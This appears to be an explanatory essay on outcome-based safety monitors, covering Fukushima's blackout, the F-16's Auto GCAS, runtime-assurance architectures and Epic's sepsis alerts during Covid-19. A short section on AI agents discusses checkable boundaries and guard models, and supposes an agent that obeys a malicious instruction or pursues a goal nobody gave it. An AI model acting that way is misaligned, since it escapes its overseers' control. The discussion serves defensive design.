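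The tank's gauge still read 65% that October, compared with about 80% before the earthquake, so the tank had not run dry and condenser A had removed only a limited amount of heat. Valves 1A and 4A may have been nearly closed, or hydrogen from the overheated fuel may have blocked the tubes. TEPCO argues that the fuel was already uncovered by 18:18 and would have been damaged whatever the operators did. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the simulation in which damage began at 18:00 supports it.

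In the station's emergency centre, staff thought the condenser was working. They had a report of steam from its vent at 16:44, and at 21:19 a crew used a temporary battery to restore the water gauge, which showed the fuel covered by 20 centimetres of water. By 22:35 the reading had risen to 59 centimetres. The reading was wrong, and the staff began to doubt it late that evening, as radiation rose and the pressure in the containment vessel reached 600 kilopascals, above its maximum operating pressure of 528.

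A backup diesel fire pump was ready at 20:50, but it could not force water into a reactor at nearly 70 times atmospheric pressure. The pressure had dropped by 02:45, but the pump had run out of fuel about an hour earlier and would not restart after the crew refuelled it.

### Seventy hours at unit 2

Unit 2 used a different system, in which steam from the reactor drives a turbine-powered pump that sends water back in. The pump switches off automatically when the water level gets too high, so the operators had to restart it from time to time. They restarted it at 15:39, two minutes before unit 2 lost its AC power.

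The pump kept running without control power, though nobody in the control room could tell. Operators confirmed that it was running at 02:55 the next morning by reading pressure gauges in the dark building. It continued until 14 March. At 13:25 that day, nearly 70 hours after the restart, the site superintendent concluded that it had stopped working.

Unit 2 kept its cooling partly by luck. The pump had switched off automatically at 15:28, and if the power had failed before the operators restarted it at 15:39, they could not have done so from the control room. Operators routinely turned the cooling systems on and off, so whether each reactor had cooling after the flood depended partly on where they were in that cycle.

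The crews at unit 2 used the extra time to lay hoses, bring up fire engines and connect batteries taken from employees' cars, which they needed to open a valve and lower the reactor's pressure. Unit 3 exploded at 11:01 on 14 March and wrecked the fire engines and hoses. After the steam-driven pump failed, the crews could not lower the pressure until 18:02, and by 19:20 the replacement fire engines had run out of fuel. Seawater injection began at 19:54. According to the gauge, the water had fallen to the top of the fuel more than two and a half hours earlier.

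### How long a blackout the rules assumed

A station blackout is the loss of all AC power at a nuclear plant. Japan's 1990 safety design guide required reactors to withstand only a short blackout, in practice about 30 minutes. Designers did not have to consider a longer one, on the assumption that workers would soon repair the power lines or the generators. The stricter American rule of 1988, 10 CFR 50.63, required each plant to show that it could cope for a set period, usually four or eight hours, depending on the reliability of its generators and grid connection.

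TEPCO reconnected units 1 and 2 to outside power on 20 March. By then the blackout had lasted more than 400 times as long as the 30 minutes assumed in Japan, and at least 25 times as long as the eight hours that many American plants planned for. Both countries' rules also assumed that the batteries would work, but at these units they failed.

A long blackout had seemed unlikely because the station had seven power lines and at least two diesel generators for each reactor. But the earthquake disconnected all the lines, which were built only to ordinary industrial earthquake standards, and the flood stopped every generator except one at unit 6. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* describes how workers used that generator to bring unit 5 under control as well.

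Okamoto (2021), in *Discussion on Station Blackout*, describes defence in depth, in which each level of protection backs up the previous one. At units 1 to 4, a single flood disabled several levels at once. Higher sea walls would help against another flood, but not against a long blackout with a different cause.

### Planning for a blackout with any cause

On 12 March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered plants to assume that a natural disaster had cut off their power and to prepare for the consequences. The result was FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". A plant first relies on installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. Its staff then connect portable pumps and generators stored on the site, and finally bring in more equipment from outside.

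The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned the order into a general rule, 10 CFR 50.155. As World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* (2019) explains, plants must be able to cool the reactor core and the used-fuel pool, and preserve the containment, after losing all normal and emergency power and the normal means of removing heat. Plants must arrange enough outside help to continue cooling indefinitely, or until the site can manage without that help, rather than for a set number of hours.

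The commissioners approved the rule by three votes to two, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. They disagreed partly about cost. Unless a new requirement for an existing plant is necessary for adequate protection, the NRC generally has to show that it would improve safety substantially and by enough to justify its cost. A broader draft by NRC staff, which also required plants to integrate the new guidelines with their existing emergency procedures, was harder to justify under that test.

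The two dissenters had a more serious objection. Under the final rule, plants must protect the portable equipment only against floods and earthquakes as severe as those in their original design basis, even where newer calculations show worse ones are possible. A flood high enough to disable the installed generators might therefore disable the portable ones too. The majority preferred to deal with the newer estimates plant by plant.

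When the commissioners voted, no American plant had needed FLEX to get through a long blackout, so the best evidence about portable equipment comes from Fukushima. Damaged roads and traffic delayed the generator trucks, which reached the station at about 22:00 on the first evening. Only one of the station's three fire engines was usable, nobody had written a procedure for pumping water into a reactor with it, and debris hid the hose connection. The fire engine began injecting water into unit 1 at about 04:00, more than 12 hours after the blackout began and about nine hours after fuel damage started, by TEPCO's estimate.

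Protected storage, marked connections and regular drills should shorten that delay considerably. But a portable low-pressure pump cannot inject water until operators have lowered the reactor's pressure, and until then FLEX depends on the installed cooling to keep the fuel covered. At unit 2, the installed cooling did this for almost three days. A plant that lost its batteries and installed cooling together, as unit 1 did, might have only two or three hours to lower the pressure and connect the pumps.

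## Automatic ground collision avoidance: a trigger that watches the outcome

The pipe-break trigger at Fukushima's unit 1 was designed to detect one fault, and it closed the condenser valves without checking whether the reactor had any other cooling. Designers build cause-based triggers like this one by listing the causes of harm they can think of and making a detector for each. An outcome-based trigger predicts the harm itself, whatever the cause, and acts while there is still time to prevent it. This is the most promising way to deal with novel disturbances, because designers don't have to foresee them.

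The best evidence for a trigger that monitors the outcome comes from the F-16 fighter jet. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over when the jet is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and gives control back to the pilot. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the jet's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, crashes of this type account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Engineers call them "controlled flight into terrain" because the aircraft works properly until it hits the ground. The pilot may have passed out in a tight turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too hard on a target.

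### When to pull up

The system doesn't try to find out which of these has happened. It continually calculates the path the jet would follow if a recovery started now and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. While that path clears the ground, the pilot keeps control. When the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

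A simplified calculation gives an idea of the distances. For a jet diving at angle γ and constant speed v, a pull-up at n times gravity loses a height of

Δh = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)].

A jet in a 60° dive at 200 metres a second loses about 480 metres of altitude in a 5 g pull-up. If it first takes a second to roll its wings level, it loses another 173 metres, so the system has to act at about 650 metres above flat ground. In level flight at the same height, the system does not need to act. The real software uses a far more detailed model of the aircraft, but it still triggers by comparing a predicted path with a map.

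Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor called "Two recover" over the radio. The student was less than four seconds from death when the system rolled the jet upright and pulled it into a climb. The same rule covered the system's first save, which had a different cause. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that pilot was diving steeply to fire at a ground target, and the system pulled him out a split second before impact.

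An alert would not have helped the unconscious student. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that earlier systems relied mainly on warnings, which did not do enough to prevent these crashes. A disoriented pilot may misread a warning or make the wrong manoeuvre, and frequent false alarms make pilots distrust warnings.

### The nuisance budget

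Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions ranks last even though it is the system's purpose. *Do no harm* comes first because a violent automatic manoeuvre can injure the pilot or throw the jet out of control. *Do not interfere* comes second because fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, and they can switch off a system that interferes. The design paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, also ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

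To find out what counts as a nuisance, researchers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Earlier projects had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but the researchers measured it in time. Time suits pilots better because 300 metres is plenty in level flight but leaves hardly more than a second in a vertical dive.

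The result was a "nuisance budget", the window in which the trigger has to fire. It begins when pilots would no longer find a recovery annoying and ends at the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. Errors in the map, the navigation data and the predicted path use up this budget, and if together they exceed it, no threshold can satisfy both requirements.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked two chevrons on the display that move toward each other as a recovery approaches. But a pilot could use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than before, or take more risks in the belief that the system will always step in. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had without the system.

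### Counting the saves

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same numbers as minimums. Even the lower count is impressive. According to Shapiro, when the system had saved four pilots, the Air Force expected it to save ten over the F-16's remaining service life.

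The number of saves alone doesn't give the system's recall, though, because recall also depends on how many jets hit the ground with the system fitted and switched on. A missing denominator also affected an earlier decision about the programme. The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours. Once he added them, the data showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who were incapacitated or reacted too slowly, rather than from combat or mechanical failure.

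The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16's fatal ground collisions. Lyons and colleagues say more cautiously that it was designed to prevent "up to 98%" of historical incidents. That figure describes past accidents, not performance in service. The flight tests are better evidence that the manoeuvre itself works. They included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If real emergencies resemble the tests, the true failure rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence.

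### Crashes that it does not cover

Many crashes involve aircraft that don't have the system. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the commander of the squadron that tested Auto GCAS believes it could have saved Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer, who died in 2001 in a jet without it. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so they can't use the existing version. In December 2025 a Taiwanese F-16 pilot passed out, and his jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's calls woke him. Another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea a month later.

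In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026), former F-16 instructor Huang Yang-te warned against blaming that loss on the missing system. Auto GCAS takes its data from the jet's mission computer, he said, so it would not have worked if that computer had failed. One fault can therefore both endanger the jet and disable its protection, which is a common-cause failure like the flooding of the panels at Fukushima.

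Navigation data is another shared dependency. In December 2023 an F-16C near Kunsan, South Korea, lost its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit in dense cloud. The pilot relied on a faulty standby instrument, became disoriented and ejected at 1,730 feet, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. The investigators reported on the pilot's instruments, not Auto GCAS, but a flight path predicted from the same navigation data would presumably have been just as unreliable.

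The system also prevents only collisions with the ground. Its terrain map doesn't include other aircraft, so the developers built a separate system for mid-air collisions (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). And the recovery lasts only seconds. If the pilot is still unconscious afterward, the system can presumably fire again at the next descent, but it can't land the jet, so the jet is safe only until the fuel runs out.

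### A simple backup for a complex controller

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a safety mechanism supervises a system while it operates. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the general design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. A complex controller runs the system, and engineers don't have to prove that it is safe. A simple monitor checks where the system is heading and switches control to a backup controller while the backup can still help. In the F-16, the pilot takes the place of the complex controller and the 5 g pull-up is the backup.

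The approach appeals mainly because engineers can't verify a large neural network to the standards that aviation requires, but may be able to verify a short manoeuvre and a rule for starting it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought that relies almost entirely on verifying the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, so that regulators can approve a machine with an unverified controller.

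"Before it is too late" means before the system leaves its recoverable set, R. Let H be the set of harmful states, such as those in which the jet has hit the ground, and let W be the largest disturbance the designers assume. R contains every state from which the backup can still keep the system out of H under any disturbance up to W. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the complex controller's next command would keep the system inside R, even under the worst disturbance up to W. If so, the command goes ahead; otherwise, the backup takes over.

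A system that starts inside R can then never reach H, because each command that goes ahead leaves it inside R and, by definition, the backup avoids harm from any state in R. The argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works or why it gave a dangerous command, so it holds for a software bug, an unconscious pilot or a cause nobody has thought of.

R depends on the particular backup. A skilled pilot might escape from a canyon by turning, but the system can only pull up, so the canyon may lie outside R even though a way out exists. W must also include how long the disturbance lasts. Unit 1's condenser could have handled a six-hour blackout without a refill, but not a nine-day one.

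### Braking before a wall

A car shows how much rests on the assumptions. Its backup brakes in a straight line, and it needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop, where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and 33 metres while braking, or about 43 metres in total. The designers therefore set the trigger at 45 metres. It doesn't matter whether the driver is asleep or the steering software has crashed, because the car will stop in time.

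On an icy or very wet road, the deceleration might be only 3 m/s², so the car needs about 77 metres to stop. The trigger still fires 45 metres from the wall, as designed, and the car hits the wall at nearly 50 km/h. The other rows of the table each change one assumption and follow from the same equations of motion.

| What differs from the design | Distance needed | Result with the trigger at 45 m |
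|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 m | Stops with 1.7 m to spare |
| Brakes give 3 m/s² instead of 6 | 77 m | Hits at 13.8 m/s |
| Reaction takes 1 s instead of 0.5 | 53 m | Hits at 10 m/s |
| Sensor reads 45 m at a true distance of 40 | 43 m | Hits at 6.3 m/s |
| Obstacle moves towards the car at 2 m/s | 51 m | Hits at 6.7 m/s |

A driver who brakes gently on a dry road, at 3 m/s², starts about 67 metres before the wall. If the trigger were set at 77 metres to allow for a slippery road, it would take over from this driver at every stop, and people would soon want to turn it off. The car too has a nuisance budget, which runs from 67 metres down to 43, and the trigger distance for a slippery road lies outside it.

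A better remedy is to measure the road's grip and adjust the trigger to match. This works as long as the grip sensor does, so the designers have replaced an assumption about the brakes with one about the sensor, which is often an improvement.

An outcome-based trigger can therefore work when the cause is unknown, but it can fail if its assumptions about sensing, the backup's performance or the size of the disturbance are wrong. A novel disturbance can make one of these assumptions false, as ice does for the car. At unit 1, the natural outcome to monitor was the water level above the fuel, but the gauge was reading wrongly, so a trigger that relied on it would not have fired.

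Even so, this is much better than a list of causes, which could never be complete. A designer can write down the assumptions behind a braking distance on one page and test each of them.

### Neural networks under supervision

The classic design requires a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance, which rules out many methods that work well in practice, including neural networks. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with a check during operation. The backup must produce a complete sequence of commands that would keep the system safe after the complex controller's next move. If the sequence passes the check, the move goes ahead and the system stores the sequence; otherwise, the system carries out the last sequence that passed.

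Either controller can then be a black box, because the system only follows plans it has already checked. In simulations of groups of F-16s, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the method provably prevented collisions. The proof extends to real aircraft only if the model used in the check predicts their motion closely enough.

Interest in the approach has grown as developers put foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots, into physical machines. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, uses Simplex as the last layer of protection because neither testing nor verification can guarantee that a machine will meet only situations its designers expected. But the agenda also bases the monitor's thresholds on testing, so a threshold could be wrong if the tests left out a condition.

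A car's perception is harder to supervise than its motion, because no stored map shows where the pedestrians are. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a car in which several AI models detect objects in parallel, and a vote excludes any model whose results differ too much from the others'. A second monitor detects objects unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the car switches to a simpler program that groups laser reflections into clusters and fits shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. If a serious problem remains, the car makes a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as an emergency stop.

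The simpler program isn't trained on data, so an unfamiliar scene can't mislead it the way it can mislead a neural network. But it relies on fixed limits for the size of each object, and a person lying in the road is a poor match for an upright cylinder. The switch to it also depends on an out-of-distribution detector, the type of monitor that did badly on sketches and zoomed photographs. The design has a good backup, but the backup starts when the scene is unfamiliar rather than when a collision is predicted. Aslam and colleagues report extensive vehicle tests of both monitors. They also acknowledge that redundancy leaves a basic problem, because the car still has to decide which of two conflicting pictures of the road is right.

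### What counts as the ground for a chatbot?

Auto GCAS has an unusually clear definition of harm. The ground is in a known place, hitting it is always bad, and the aircraft's path over the next few seconds is highly predictable. A general-purpose AI system that answers questions and writes software has no such definition. The damage from an answer may happen weeks later and somewhere else, and the same chemistry explanation may help a student or a poisoner. Even for cars, Aslam and colleagues describe translating a goal such as recognising pedestrians into pixel-level requirements as a "major open issue". A goal such as "Do not help anyone cause serious harm" is much harder to translate into something a program can measure.

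Developers can draw narrower boundaries that software can check exactly. They might forbid an AI agent to connect to addresses outside an approved list, delete records from a live database or spend more than $100. As with Auto GCAS, the main advantage of these rules is that they work whatever the cause, whether the agent has a bug, has read a malicious instruction or is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. The main limit is also the same, because each system prevents only the outcomes it covers. Auto GCAS keeps a jet from hitting the ground but not another jet, and an agent that follows all three rules can still write insecure code.

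For harms such as manipulation or dangerous advice, the usual substitute is a guard model that judges the text. The guard model learns the boundary from examples. A change in the inputs can therefore shift its scores even when the danger is the same, as if the F-16's terrain map became less accurate whenever the pilot flew somewhere new.

An AI agent also may not have a backup that can undo its action. Software can copy a file before an agent deletes it, which makes the deletion recoverable. But an email to a stranger can't be recalled, so a trigger has to act before the agent sends it. The monitor then has to judge the message on its content alone, because it has no equivalent of the aircraft's projected path or terrain map.

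## Hospital sepsis alerts during the Covid-19 pandemic

Unlike Auto GCAS, which flies the jet itself, a hospital alert protects a patient only if somebody responds to it. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss, so many American hospitals use software that scores each patient's risk. The Epic Sepsis Model is perhaps the most widespread of these programs. Its maker, Epic Systems, also sells the record-keeping software those hospitals use. In spring 2020, the pandemic changed the mix of patients in those hospitals within weeks.

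### What the model predicted

Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs as demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures.

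Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan told Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, that the score, which runs from 0 to 100, gives the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan set its threshold at 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that at two Houston hospitals the software recalculated the score every 15 minutes. Once the score had reached 6, a warning interrupted the doctor or nurse, but only when they opened that patient's chart.

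The model had a weakness even before the pandemic, because some of its inputs reflected what staff already suspected. It counted antibiotics as a sign of risk, for example, but doctors often start antibiotics because they think a patient has sepsis. In Colorado, Bennett and colleagues found that the score reached 5 a median of seven hours after staff first tested the patient's lactate, which they commonly do when they suspect sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before any tests or treatment.

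### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, from November 2019 to late April 2020. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Because the virus arrived at different times, they aligned the hospitals' data by the date of their first Covid-19 case. The figures below are daily averages for all 24 hospitals combined.

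| Week starting (days from first case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first Covid-19 case to three weeks after it, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and it was 23% when the study ended.

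Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of their healthier patients were gone. Their absence could raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share to only 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 extra alerts a day.

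This change would have been easy to detect, but it was much harder to tell what the extra alerts meant. By the third week of the outbreak, an average hospital in the study had fewer than 300 patients, and chance alone would typically move its daily share by about two percentage points. A statistical alarm of the kind described earlier would soon have caught a six-point rise, although the change was less consistent at the smaller hospitals.

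### Sicker patients or a worse model?

Severe Covid-19 and bacterial sepsis can both cause fever, fast breathing, a racing heart and low blood oxygen. A model with fixed weights adds the same amount to its risk score for a fever whatever the cause. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021), a letter to a medical journal, states that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. If so, the pandemic caused more than a covariate shift, because it also changed the right answer for a given set of inputs.

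Changes in how staff order tests can also raise risk scores. In a supplement to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which the timing of the order contributed more to a model's predictions than the result did for up to 86% of laboratory tests. They warn that scores may rise artificially when staff order tests routinely as part of a standard set. A hospital that introduced a standard set of tests for Covid-19 patients could therefore have had more alerts even if its patients were no sicker. How much this contributed to alerts in 2020 is unknown.

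But many of the extra alerts may have been correct. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* points out that the consensus definitions of sepsis don't depend on the type of germ, although many clinicians have equated sepsis with bacterial infection. A patient whose organs are failing because of Covid-19 has sepsis. *The impact of comorbidities and COVID-19* cites a meta-analysis of more than 37,000 patients that found viral sepsis in 17.7% of Covid-19 patients on ordinary wards and 77.9% of those in intensive care. Even a perfect sepsis model would raise more alerts as a hospital filled with such patients.

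Even a correct alert could prompt the wrong response. Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't work against viruses.

The 24-hospital study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the extra alerts were right. There is some reason to think the model did get worse. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses. The pandemic probably made many hospitals more like these. I think both explanations are probably partly right, but how much each contributed is unknown.

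### Michigan switches the alerts off

The University of Michigan stopped the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. Nurses had reported far too many alerts, at levels that Singh told Piatek "felt untenable". The hospital's committee in charge of clinical AI, which Singh led, made the decision.

Singh co-wrote both the letter by Finlayson and colleagues and the 24-hospital study, but the two describe the episode differently. The letter calls the alerts "spurious" and attributes them to a change in patients' demographic characteristics. The study, published four months later, says that cancelled surgeries and sicker patients can explain the higher share of patients with alerts. The study's more cautious account fits the evidence better. The nurses had more alerts than they could handle, whether or not the alerts were wrong.

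Hospital staff can come to ignore a monitor that fires too often, or switch it off, during an emergency, when more patients are in danger. This is hard to avoid with alerts that need a human response, because the same emergency raises patients' risk scores and takes up the staff's time. People who remotely assist driverless cars can become overloaded in the same way.

At Michigan, switching off the alerts may have done little harm. Ostermayer and colleagues cite an earlier study of admitted patients in which the model identified only 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. The committee's choice would have been harder with a better model. The hospital later resumed the alerts and used them until the revised version of the model replaced it in 2024.

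### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue, also called alert fatigue, is people's tendency to respond less often or more slowly when they receive many alarms and most need no action. The 24-hospital study counted alerts but did not measure how staff responded to them.

A 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, which Ostermayer and colleagues cite, measured how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer reminders. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. But clinicians did not become steadily less responsive to new reminders as the months passed. If clinicians respond to sepsis alerts the same way, a sudden surge could quickly make them less responsive. The exact percentages probably don't carry over, though,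 because reminders in a clinic differ greatly from an emergency on a ward.

Ignoring an alert can also be reasonable when the alert system has a poor record. At the Houston hospitals in 2023, sepsis followed within six hours in only 7.6% of the encounters with an alert, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would usually have been right. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

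One remedy is to interrupt staff less often. Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, sorted patients into four risk groups and limited interruptive alerts to the top two, according to *Alert to Action*. Another is to set the threshold according to how many alerts staff can handle. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) tested this idea on past records of 85,160 encounters at eight New York hospitals, but not in a trial on the wards. Thresholds based only on predicted risk gave worse results than those that accounted for staff capacity, and a model that ranked patients more accurately could still do less good.

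### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the ones before it. Hospitals can train it on their own patients. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Singh had criticised Epic for defining sepsis by billing codes alone. The new version instead uses Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure.

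*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Each system had first trained the model on its own patients. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The table shows the results at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

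| Health system | Threshold | AUROC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per sepsis case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The thresholds differ so much that copying one hospital's setting to another would be a mistake. The test also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

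Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts, for instance for eight hours after the first. In their simulation, this greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones were still false. However, in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that silencing cut the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They used a version of the model that had not been trained on local patients and checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. They suggest that silencing alerts after an early false one often suppresses a later one that would have been correct.

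That result may make silencing look worse than it is. If a patient develops sepsis ten hours after an alert, this method counts the alert as false, even though it may have led a nurse to monitor the patient more closely. Still, a hospital that silences alerts should check which ones it is losing.

### Recalibrating a hospital model

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match recent outcomes without rebuilding the model. A common method uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, and fits two numbers, a and b, to recent patients:

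new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

Suppose that only 3% of patients with a score of 6 now develop sepsis, instead of 6%. If b stays at 1, a is about −0.72, and a patient needs an old score of nearly 12 to reach a new score of 6. This would reduce the number of alerts. But recalibration keeps patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so it can't help if Covid-19 patients now rank above patients with bacterial sepsis.

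Studies from the pandemic suggest that recalibration would often have been useful. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* tested a model made for Covid-19 patients on 2,892 later admissions to the same six hospitals. The model still ranked patients well, but a smaller share of its warnings were correct, probably because fewer patients were dying or needing ventilators. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports a similar pattern in predictions of death after surgery.

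Recalibration requires recent patients whose outcomes are known, but in 2020 the share of patients with alerts doubled in about three weeks. Data without outcome labels may not be much of a substitute. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* used old intensive care records to test a sepsis model on patients admitted years after those in its training data. Adding 1,500 recent patients without outcome labels barely changed the number of missed cases.

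The sepsis labels are also less reliable than they look, because researchers usually apply Sepsis-3 in a way that counts a patient as septic only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help produce the label used to judge whether the alert was correct. Wong and colleagues say that this kind of drift, in which a model changes the behaviour that produces its labels, has no standard solution.

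Finlayson and colleagues recommend a governing committee, regular checks of accuracy and calibration, and an easy way for clinicians to report odd results. They list temporary deactivation and retraining as possible responses to unexpected events such as a new disease, depending on the cause. They also suggest running a model silently before it goes live. Mass General Brigham, one of the four systems in the 2020 study, did this with the revised Epic model, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Weekly checks over nearly 200,000 encounters in 2024 found no loss of accuracy. No upheaval comparable to the pandemic occurred in those months, so the test shows only that the model was stable in ordinary conditions.

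### Remedies tested on current patients

Local training has the best prospective evidence for accuracy, from the 2026 studies by Wong et al. and Dutta et al., but neither study measured whether patients did better.

Evidence about survival comes from other alert systems. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a prospective study of the TREWS alert system, covering more than 590,000 encounters, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. However, clinicians may respond faster to patients who are already more likely to survive.

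Among the remedies, a model called COMPOSER most directly addresses the problem of 2020. Before it predicts sepsis, it checks whether a patient falls outside the conditions it was designed for. *Development and Validation of SXI++ LNM Algorithm for Sepsis Prediction* (2025) cites a study at UC San Diego in which deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after the hospital introduced COMPOSER. The study did not assign patients at random, and it tested the whole system, so the contribution of the check is unknown. In a pandemic, the check might prevent thousands of false alerts by excluding Covid-19 patients from scoring, but nurses and doctors would then have to watch those patients for sepsis without the model.

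## Driverless cars: when stopping or pulling over adds to the danger

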